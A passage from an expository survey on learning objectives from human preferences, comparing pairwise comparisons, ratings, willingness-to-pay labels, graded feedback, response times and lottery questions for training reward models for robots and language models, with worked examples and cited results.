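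Wang, Liu and Jin acknowledge that the interface can need many comparisons. They also adapted one learner to use comparisons directly, which reduced the growth in comparisons from d³ to d but made the number also depend on how hard the environment was to learn.

The theorem compares learning from human comparisons with learning from true rewards, which are rarely available. The theory is less decisive about whether comparisons are better than human ratings. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) analyses a simpler setting, in which no choice affects later ones. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the paper finds that under one model of biased human ratings, a standard method stays a fixed distance from the best policy, while a method based on comparisons has no such fixed gap. But this advantage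 comes from assuming that ratings are more biased than comparisons. If both are equally biased and uncertain, the analysis gives comparisons no provable advantage.

### Language models

Comparisons have since become a standard way to train language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents the Bradley–Terry reward model as the standard design. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) tests that design alongside a newer alternative, a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it.

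Nobody has a true score for most of what a language model writes, so researchers can't repeat Christiano and colleagues' test in full. They can still check whether reward models learn more from comparisons or from ratings. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same answers. Annotators rated two answers to the same question from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on the data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

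| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by how much better the winner was | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Training on ratings worked slightly better than training on plain comparisons, even though the test consists of comparisons. But the annotators gave these ratings while looking at both answers, which cancels out any shift in their standards. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. The comparisons therefore added information, which may explain why using both kinds of data worked best.

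Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then used their best reward model, which had learned from both ratings and comparisons, to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model's score on Arena Hard, a test in which GPT-4-Turbo judges answers to difficult questions, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Direct preference optimisation on the comparisons alone left the score at about 53. The training methods also differed, so the gap doesn't measure whether ratings work better than comparisons. Training with the same reward model but a second reinforcement-learning algorithm produced a score of only 58.6, so the choice of algorithm had a large effect.

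The gap between ratings and comparisons was much wider for smaller models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) used the same collection of answers to train reward models from 40 language models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Training on ratings produced the better reward model for 37 of the 40. The average RewardBench score was 75.6 with ratings and 62.6 with comparisons, and guessing would score about 50.

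The rating-trained reward model had more information to learn from, because each answer came with five ratings. A pair of answers gave it ten numbers but gave the comparison-trained model only one choice. The program also used some of the comparisons to decide how to combine the five ratings into one score. The comparison-trained models often overfitted or trained unstably, so better training might have helped them. Ahrabian and colleagues think the gap shrinks as models get stronger, which would fit the near tie at 70 billion parameters. Their results support this only weakly, because Gemma 2 9B, the model with the best rating-trained score, had an above-average gap of almost 16 points.

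In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on people's scores from 1 to 5 and another on their choices between pairs of images, then used each to train an image generator. Training with the scores led to finer textures and fewer flaws, and they used scores for all the reward models of this kind in their final system. They attribute the improvement to scores showing how good each image is, rather than only which of two is better.

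The researchers' evidence is a handful of example images, and the two groups of annotators had different instructions. Those who scored images judged quality and realism, while those who compared them considered first whether each image matched its description, then whether it was distorted, and last its texture and beauty. The researchers expected most pairs to be tied on the first two criteria, but any pair that wasn't tied trained the reward model for comparisons on something other than beauty.

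Unlike White and colleagues' work with robots, none of these experiments with language models and images gave people equal time for each method. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' annotators read each pair of answers once and then gave both kinds of judgement, so the reading time can't be divided between the methods. For long answers, reading may take up most of the annotators' time. Once someone has read both answers, asking for two ratings and a comparison takes little more time than asking for either alone, and the combination produced the best reward model.

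## Which parts of the objective do comparisons leave undetermined?

Comparisons never make an objective fully identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would leave parts of it undetermined. A planner can't learn those parts by asking more questions of the same kind. How much remains undetermined depends on what people compare and on whether they make mistakes.

| What people compare | What unlimited answers leave open |
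|---|---|
| Outcomes that are certain to happen, without error | Everything except the order |
| Lotteries, without error | The zero point and the unit of the scale |
| Outcomes that are certain to happen, with errors that follow a known link function | The zero point |

### Knowing the order doesn't settle a gamble

Suppose a bakery's robot has to deliver a cake. In outcome A the cake arrives tonight, in B it arrives tomorrow, and in C it arrives ruined. The slow road always leads to B. The fast road is bumpy and equally likely to lead to A or C.

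If A scores 1 and C scores 0, a customer whose party is tomorrow afternoon might value B at 0.9, while one whose party is tonight might value it at 0.1. The fast road gives an even chance of A or C, which averages 0.5, and the slow road gives B. The robot should therefore take the slow road for tomorrow's party and the fast road for tonight's. But both customers prefer A to B and B to C, so if they make no mistakes, the robot will get the same answers from both, however often it asks them to compare the three outcomes.

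A century ago, economists argued about whether choices reveal more than an order of preference. According to the decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that people's choices are the only secure evidence about utility. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. If choices could reveal only the order, maximising average utility would make no sense, because the best gamble would depend on which numbers the economist picked.

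Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe an exception in which comparisons determine the relative sizes of rewards as well as their order. It can arise when an objective adds up rewards over time. Suppose a robot washes dishes, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If someone finds washing one pan exactly as good as washing two plates in a row, the pan must be worth 1.9 plates, even though the person gave no numbers. This works only if the values really do add up and the person happens to find two options equally good. In other environments, comparisons determine very little about the sizes of rewards. For example, if only one step ever earns a reward, any positive number for it fits the answers.

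### Lotteries reveal the sizes

The philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order in which someone ranks outcomes. Von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Morgenstern.

To measure the value of B on a scale where C is worth 0 and A is worth 1, the robot offers a customer a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. It then varies p until the customer finds the two equally good. If that happens at p = 0.9, B is worth 0.9. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so ten error-free answers locate B's value to within about 0.001. The method also works for outcomes better than A or worse than C. If the customer finds A exactly as good as an even chance of C or some better outcome D, then D is worth 2.

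This assumes that people value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. They do so if and only if they satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which the textbook lists as follows:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and indifference carries over in the same way.
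- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, then replacing B with A in a lottery never makes the lottery worse.
- **Reduction.** The person cares about the final chance of each outcome, and not about how many stages the lottery has.

The theorem also shows how far the preferences fix the utility function. If u is one function that predicts them, any other such function v has the form

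v = a × u + b, where a is positive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the standard phrase for this, "unique up to positive affine transformation". Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zero points and units, but the larger of two temperature differences in Celsius is also the larger in Fahrenheit.

The choice of a and b doesn't affect which lottery a planner picks if it maximises the average score. Multiplying every score by 3 and adding 7, for example, leaves the best lottery the same. The unit, which a sets, does matter if developers train a language model with a penalty for changing too much. Doubling every score then has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the penalty. Comparisons don't determine the unit, so the developers have to choose it.

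People may not satisfy the axioms, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many reject completeness as a requirement of rationality, because someone may have no view about how two options compare. Most decision theorists ask only that people could fill such gaps without contradicting themselves. Continuity fails for a customer who prefers the cake tonight but won't accept even a tiny risk of ruining it, so no finite score describes how bad that customer thinks C is.

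Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* reviews empirical and conceptual criticism of expected utility theory. A famous example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. A planner that fits utilities to such answers will get different numbers depending on which lotteries it asks about.

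### Mistakes reveal them too

A robot can learn how strongly its customers prefer one option to another without using lotteries, if the customers sometimes choose the option they like less. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and both customers score A at 2 and C at 0. The customer with a party tomorrow scores B at 1.8, and the customer with a party tonight scores it at 0.2.

| | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C |
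|---|---|---|
| Party tomorrow | 55% | 86% |
| Party tonight | 86% | 55% |

Both customers usually prefer A to B and B to C, so a robot that records only the majority answer can't tell them apart. If it records how often each customer gives each answer, it can invert the link function to recover the gaps between the scores and choose the right road for each customer.

An unreliable judge can therefore be more informative than a perfect one. If neither customer ever made a mistake, every percentage in the table would be 100%. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for trajectories, where unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind determine more about the reward than unlimited error-free ones.

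They also warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If customers pressed the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the options, they would choose the better option 90% of the time in every comparison, and the robot would learn only the order. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes become rarer along a particular curve as the gap in value between two options grows, and the steepness of that curve has to be known as well. If someone judges more carefully than the model assumes, they will make fewer mistakes, and the robot will overestimate all the gaps.

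A more serious problem is that the percentages measure how easily people can tell which option is better, which may have little to do with how much better it is. For example, the two kitchen plans differ only in whether the robot wipes the tap. If people notice the difference, they may choose the cleaner tap 99% of the time, which the model converts to a score gap of 4.6. A broken cup lowered the score by only 2.2 in the earlier kitchen example, so a planner using these scores would break two cups to get the tap wiped.

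If 86% of customers choose B over C, the other 14% may have chosen C by mistake, or they may really prefer it.

### If nobody knows the link function

Wang, Liu and Jin built an interface that turns comparisons into rewards. It requires a known link function whose slope never falls to zero, and they give two small examples to show why.

In the example for their Lemma 2, an agent can end up in a best, a middle or a worst state. People choose the best over the middle 70% of the time, the middle over the worst 80%, and the best over the worst 90.3%. The logistic curve fits these answers exactly. So does a curve made of straight lines, on which the probability is 0.5 plus the gap in scores up to a gap of 0.3, and then rises about half as fast. The two curves imply different scores:

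| Link function | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
| Straight lines | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

Now let the agent choose between the middle state for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best state and a 39% chance of the worst. The gamble averages −0.024 with the logistic scores, so the agent should refuse it. With the other scores it averages +0.005, so the agent should accept. Unlimited comparisons of the three states wouldn't show which is right. (The paper prints the two chances the wrong way round, which would make the certain option better in both cases. The argument works with the chances given here.)

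In this example, the two curves disagree only about gambles with a chance of success between 60% and about 62%, and the wrong choice there loses little. The uncertainty is much greater if the link function could be any increasing curve. The percentages then show only that the gap between middle and worst is larger than the gap between best and middle, because people compare middle and worst correctly more often. The chance of success at which the gamble becomes worthwhile could be anything from 50% to 100%. This is still enough for the agent to refuse a fair coin toss between the best and worst states. Comparisons with more states would narrow the range by ranking more gaps by size.

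More answers can also rule out some curves. With Thurstone's bell-curve noise, the first two percentages would imply that people choose the best state over the worst 91.4% of the time, instead of 90.3%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,000 answers on that pair.

Lemma 3 deals with a perfectly reliable judge, who always chooses the best state over the middle and the middle over the worst. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these answers, as do scores of 1, 0 and −0.5. A fair coin toss between best and worst averages −0.25 with the first set of scores and +0.25 with the second. The agent therefore can't tell whether the toss is better or worse than the middle state, which scores 0 in both sets, even if it knows that the judge never errs.

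### Rewards that arrive step by step

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to an agent's step-by-step rewards would not affect how people compare its behaviour. They assumed unlimited comparisons and an environment with a finite number of situations and actions.

If people compare complete trajectories and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, two kinds of change make no difference to the answers. One is any change to the reward for steps that the agent can never reach. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every situation and changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ to

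new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount rate, which sets how much less each later step counts. The potential has to be the same in every possible starting situation and zero wherever the task ends.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0 for the first half of a job and 10 for finishing, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The total is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the halfway point is given a potential of 5, the robot gets 4.5 for reaching it and 5 for finishing, so the total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Comparisons of complete jobs can't show which version is right. This doesn't matter for planning, because the change shifts every trajectory's total by the same amount and leaves the best behaviour the same. The robot can't exploit the new reward by going back and forth, because it loses 5 each time it returns from the halfway point to the start.

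People could determine the reward for every possible step if they compared segments of any length, including an empty segment, whose total reward is zero. If people choose a single step over the empty segment 75% of the time, that step's reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. But it isn't clear what someone would imagine when comparing a robot's movement with nothing at all.

People often compare clips of equal length, and these comparisons also can't determine whether a constant should be added to the reward for every step. Adding 1 per step raises both clips' totals equally, so the answers stay the same. But it can change the best behaviour if the agent decides when to stop. Suppose a robot could finish a job in 10 steps for a total of 10, or take 50 steps for a total of 8. With the extra 1 per step, the totals become 20 and 58, so the slower option is now better. Designers can prevent this by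 giving every attempt the same length, or by asking people to compare clips of different lengths.

The unreachable steps become a problem if the environment changes. A robot trained in a kitchen without glasses has no evidence about how bad it is to break one, so its reward model could assign any value to breaking a glass. Comparisons do have an advantage here over learning from an expert's behaviour. Suppose carrying a tray quickly succeeds 90% of the time, and the true rewards are +1 for success and −5 for dropping the tray. The average reward is 0.4. Rewards of 0 for success and +4 for dropping the tray have the same average, so an expert would behave identically with either. On a slippery floor where half the trays fall, the averages would be −2 and +2. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards learned from behaviour alone can be arbitrarily wrong after such a change. If a person prefers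 a safe delivery to a dropped tray, that single comparison rules out the second set of rewards.

According to one analysis, if an agent stays in one environment, noisy comparisons determine enough of the objective to find the best policy, but error-free comparisons may not do so when actions have random results. The analysis assumes that people's answers follow its model of how they make comparisons, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely to hold perfectly.

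### If no scores fit the answers

So far each outcome has had a true score. Pukdee and colleagues start from the comparisons instead and ask when Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce them. They can exactly when every outcome can be given a positive strength h such that the odds that A beats B equal h(A)/h(B). The odds that A beats C must then equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C, as in the first kitchen fit, where 3 to 1 and 9 to 1 gave 27 to 1.

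They prove that the condition holds whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a question come from two independent sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the preferred source to its frequency in the rejected source. Suppose a developer labels every answer from a strong model as preferred and every answer from a weak model as rejected. The strong model gives answer Y 20% of the time and the weak model gives it 5% of the time, so Y's score is ln 4, or 1.39. Both models give answer Z 10% of the time, so its score is 0. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that Y will beat Z in 80% of the comparisons between them, which matches the data.

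Nobody judged any answers in this example, yet the model fits perfectly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure quality. They may only measure how typical an answer is of the strong model, including its stylistic habits.

The two sources aren't independent if people produce the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that Bradley–Terry may not suit the data, although it doesn't prove that the model fails.

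The fitting procedure returns scores even when no scores can reproduce people's answers. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these are the scores whose predictions come closest to the true percentage of answers favoring each option, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often, so the scores depend on which comparisons the developer asked for as well as on what people prefer.

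The number of times people compare each pair can change a planner's decision. In the kitchen example with contradictory answers, 100 answers per pair gave A, B and C scores of 2.10, 1.44 and 0. If people had compared A with C 1,000 times instead, with the same preferences, the scores would be 1.48, 1.09 and 0. Suppose the robot must choose between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The gamble averages 1.47 with the first set of scores, which beats B, but only 1.04 with the second, which makes B the better choice.

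Pukdee and colleagues also measured how much extra data helps. They simulated comparisons that fit the Bradley–Terry model and others that don't, and trained a small neural network on each. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted percentages fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points when the comparisons fit the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't. In the second case, the learned scores kept getting closer to the best-fitting ones, but even those can't reproduce the true percentages.

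### More answers, other pairs or another question

More comparisons help most when outcomes have similar scores. When Pukdee and colleagues spread out the scores in a simulation without changing their order, the network learned the order much better from a small sample of comparisons. The advantage shrank as the sample grew.

Settling other parts of the objective requires comparing different pairs, chosen to cover the differences that will matter later. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage with a number they call connectivity. In their simulations, choosing pairs for better connectivity helped when the scores were far apart, but not when they were so close that noise was the main problem.

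They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety were right 74% and 75% of the time. The model trained on SHP reached 78%, although its scores were less spread out, and SHP had far higher connectivity to the test set. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82%. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and connectivity didn't predict the whole order, because the dataset with the lowest connectivity slightly outperformed the one with the second lowest. But the results suggest that collecting another 10,000 safety comparisons may be a poor way to learn what people want from answers to general requests, such as for a recipe.

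If its customers never make mistakes, more answers or different pairs won't help the robot with the cake. It needs to ask how much better one outcome is than another. One reliable answer is enough, to the question of whether the customer would rather have the cake tomorrow or take an even chance of getting it tonight or ruined. To choose a road, the robot needs to know only whether B is worth more than 0.5, not whether it is worth 0.8 or 0.9. Wang, Liu and Jin's impossibility results assume that people compare only trajectories the agent has actually produced, which rules out asking about the gamble.

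## Can people report how much better one option is?

If comparisons don't show how much better one outcome is than another, the obvious remedy is to ask people. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers of language models have to do this, because ordinary comparisons aren't always enough to determine which model is best.

### Two models and two prompts

People normally compare two answers to the same prompt, which is the question or instruction given to a language model. Their choices show which answer is better, but not which prompt matters more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always select the best available model from such choices alone.

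The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better poem. A developer who cares more about the medical question prefers model 1, while a developer who cares more about the poem prefers model 2. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they would supply identical comparisons, however many they collected. A training method given identical data returns the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

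Counting wins doesn't show how much better one model is than another. In the paper's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves the answers to two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is much worse overall.

Training does involve trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it started.

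The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose the improved option, so an obvious but trivial improvement, such as a wiped tap, can look large. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, people would nearly always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would treat these two improvements as equally large.

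### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for willingness to pay, the most that someone would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five hired labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers with experience of judging language models. Each time, a labeller ranked two answers and typed in an amount. The labellers said informally that this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

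One high value, 6.34, went to an answer that listed common data structures, where the alternative was just the error message "#NAME?". A low value, 0.13, went to an explanation of the term "nuclear family" that was slightly more formal and informative than the alternative.

The reward model then learns to make the gap between two scores match the stated amount w, by minimising

loss = the sum over all pairs of (r_better − r_worse − w)².

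If people accurately report how much better one answer is than the other for every pair, fitting a reward model to those gaps always leads to the best available model. In most of their experiments, Whitfill and Slocum used a version of DPO that fits the same gaps without a separate reward model.

Whitfill and Slocum first tested the method on two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. Labellers chose between the answers to each prompt, stated what the improvements were worth as payments, and said which model they preferred overall. Each training method then selected a model using only the judgements about single prompts. The selection matched the labeller's overall preference in 90.3% of 401 cases when the method used payments and 83.3% when it used choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the selection was acceptable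 92% of the time with payments and 33% with choices. The true advantage of payments may be smaller, because Whitfill and Slocum had tried several set-ups in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

In a simulation, a program supplied the exact gap between two answers' scores. Training on the gaps produced an average reward 50% higher than training on choices. Real labellers are less exact, and with their judgements the results were mixed:

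| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance (judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

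The model trained on payments was hardly better at favouring the preferred answer. It did better on the pairs that mattered most and worse on style, as one would expect if it had learned to prioritise important improvements. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than half a percentage point.

These differences are small and were reported without error bars. The first row also depends heavily on β, the weight on the penalty for changing the model. Payments led 65% to 50% with a smaller β, but both methods scored 34% with a larger one.

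Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley–Terry misestimates how much better one option is, because the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve for the noise in judging a single pair, and the gaps between options can have any distribution across pairs. Whitfill and Slocum have better evidence from predicting payments for new pairs, where training on payments gave a squared error 56% lower than training on choices, though this test favours the method trained on payments.

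### Do the answers have to be numbers?

The theorem depends on which pairs people compare. If a developer compared models 1 and 2 as wholes, a single choice would settle which one to use. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers made this kind of choice in the experiment with three prompts. The paper's mathematics also starts from a developer's ranking of all possible models, including models that answer at random. If that ranking satisfies the usual axioms, it determines the relative size of every improvement.

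Comparing whole models is slow. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. A developer could instead ask people to compare small bundles, for example whether correcting one medical error is better than correcting two spelling mistakes. These comparisons supply the trade-off that comparisons within each prompt leave out.

Bundles also help when results depend on luck. Suppose a robot's new way of washing up saves a second but breaks a plate one time in ten. If people compare single runs, the new way wins 90% of the time. If they compare bundles of 20 runs, about 88% of the new way's bundles will contain a broken plate, and people will usually choose the old way. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) analyses how large the bundles need to be for people's preferences to match the average values of the two policies.

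Labellers see both answers when they put a price on the difference, so payments have the same protection against shifting standards as comparisons. But the amounts are still miscalibrated, as they were when Kahneman and colleagues' simulated juries named sums in dollars.

Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This works if everyone judges a similar mix of pairs, but if one labeller received most of the medical questions, the correction would wrongly shrink that person's large values. The final dataset also mixes amounts of money with judgements made relative to a reference improvement worth 1. On a small set of shared examples, labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

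A dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and the same correction removes much of that difference. The correction doesn't help if a dollar's value to one person changes with how much they have already spent. The proof that payments lead to the best model assumes that this value stays constant.

The labellers also never paid anything, so their answers may suffer from hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay when the money is real. Whitfill and Slocum think this difference is usually not large, and cite a 2005 meta-analysis in support. If everyone doubled every amount, it would do no harm, because only the relative sizes matter. But people may exaggerate more for some improvements than for others, which would distort the relative sizes. For instance, they might overstate what they would pay for safer advice but not for tidier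 prose.

### Grades and sliders

A more familiar way to ask for strength of preference is to offer grades such as "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better". The developer must then decide how large a score gap each grade represents. For Llama 2, an earlier language model, Meta's researchers tried requiring the preferred response to lead by 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the grade.

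Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Their model adds logistic noise to the gap in scores, and the grade depends on which boundaries the result falls between. Suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3. If one answer leads by 2, the model predicts that people will call it significantly better 27% of the time, better 35% and slightly better 20%. In the remaining 18% of cases, they will call the answers equal or prefer the other one.

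Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets that grade comparisons on a seven-point scale, from significantly worse to significantly better. On 448 new pairs, one of these models predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Adding grade boundaries to an already trained model gave at best 16.1% and 48.7%. Training on grades also helped models pick the better answer. In one test on RewardBench, a model trained this way made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

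The researchers' main method, which learns the boundaries, beat all three alternatives with hand-set numbers in 7 of 12 cases across two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models.

Asking people how much better one answer is brings back calibration problems, but some are easy to correct. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every grade by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original data, because the boundaries between grades moved too. But the model uses the same boundaries for all annotators, so if one person says "significantly better" where another says "slightly better", it will treat this as a difference between the answers.

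*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing grades across people. It ranks each annotator's comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the stronger ones. On a dataset where people had marked each preference as slight or clear, this improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Ranking comparisons by how much four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points. But measuring agreement takes several people, and it doesn't show how much a difference matters, since they would agree as readily about a spelling mistake as about a medical error.

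Offering more grades isn't always useful. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that finer grades make learning easier if people's answers are unbiased on average. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) studies a method in which a person uses a number of cards to show how much better one option is. Allowing more cards helped if the person was consistent and accurate, but not if their imprecision grew at least in proportion to the number of cards.

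A slider lets people report how much better one option is in many small steps. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people watched two videos of a robot serving a drink and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. People can differ in how large a gap in value between the options makes them push the slider all the way. If one person does so at a gap of 2 and another at a gap of 4, then at a gap of 2 the first person pushes the slider to the end and the second only halfway. The problem of calibration therefore returns, but the robot estimates each person's scale along with their preferences.

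In two studies, with 18 and 14 people, the robot predicted people's later slider answers better after ten slider questions than after ten choices that allowed "about equal". But people didn't like the behaviour it learned from the slider significantly more than the behaviour it learned from choices. They found choices slightly easier and didn't rate the slider as more expressive. Their answers were also noisy, and the researchers used pilot trials to set the noise at a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1.

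### Measuring how long people take

Response times could reveal strength without an extra question. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value. In the simplest version, a gap of r gives

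chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

average decision time = tanh(r) / r,

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Time is in arbitrary units, and a choice between equally good options takes 1 unit on average.

| Gap | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

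People's choices are nearly the same whether the reward gap between two options is 3 or 6, but they decide in half the time when the gap is 6. When rewards are learned from choices alone, the error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. Sawarni and colleagues prove that also using response times avoids this growth when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

Response times may also help when nobody knows the link function. In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) give a condition on response times under which choices reveal preferences without any assumption about the noise distribution. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt to new people from a few examples of their answers, but that choices with response times can be.

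Decision times are hard to compare across people because people work at different speeds. In the drift-diffusion model, someone who waits for twice as much evidence takes about two and a half times as long to decide when the gap between the options is 1. Reading time adds to the total and varies with the text. Decision times therefore have calibration problems, as reported numbers do.

Kaufmann and colleagues reduce these problems by ranking response times only within each person. In simulations, their method matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% as much data. It performed poorly with real times from the crowdworkers who had marked preferences as slight or clear. Those workers also answered other questions about each pair, which may have hidden the time they spent choosing. Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the times in their experiments, including those for real images, so their results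 don't show whether the method works with people.

Even when measured accurately, the time a person takes to choose may not reflect how much better one option is. Someone may spot a spelling mistake at once but need a minute to find a dangerous dose in a paragraph of medical advice, though the dose matters far more. People may also choose quickly because they don't care which option they get.

### Asking which choice is easier

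Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, propose showing a person two pairs of trajectories. The person says which pair is easier to tell apart, then chooses the better trajectory in that pair only. If easier pairs have larger gaps in value, each answer ranks the two gaps by size. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit.

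The customer who needs a cake for tomorrow's party may find it hard to choose between delivery tonight and delivery tomorrow, but easy to choose between delivery tomorrow and a ruined cake. The second gap in value is then larger. If a ruined cake is worth 0, delivery tomorrow is therefore worth more than half as much as delivery tonight, which is enough for the robot to choose the slow road.

The method avoids most calibration problems because people say which of two of their own preferences is stronger, without reporting how strong either one is. Feng and colleagues report faster learning and easier questions, particularly on simulated control tasks.

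*DAPPER* (2025) tested whether people find similar robot behaviours harder to tell apart. Participants called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but none of the pairs beyond a certain difference. The researchers had told them what to aim for, so the test shows that pairs are easier to compare when the visible difference is larger, but not that they are easier when the difference is more important. A pair that differs by a spelling mistake would be easier to compare than one that differs by a subtle medical error, even though the medical error matters more. Asking people which difference matters more would measure importance directly, though they might find that question harder.

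### The standard gamble

The lottery questions that measured the value of a late cake are called the standard gamble, and they could also measure the value of corrections. If a developer considers a guaranteed correction of a spelling mistake exactly as good as a 1% chance of correcting a medical error, the medical correction is worth 100 times as much.

With a lottery, people only make choices, so their answers don't depend on a personal rating scale. The lottery also measures importance directly, regardless of how easy the errors are to spot. But the results are unreliable for people who choose as in the Allais paradox. Small chances are also a problem, because if someone reacts the same way to 1% and 0.1%, the value of the medical correction is uncertain by a factor of ten.

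Questions about lotteries also become harder to answer as they become more precise. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that exact preferences can be recovered only from decisions arbitrarily close to the point where a person would switch options, which are probably the hardest to make. Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery choices for language models to future work. But as in the cake example, one rough question may be enough. A developer choosing between correcting one medical error and correcting two equally minor spelling mistakes only needs to say whether a 50% chance of the medical correction is better than one certain spelling correction.

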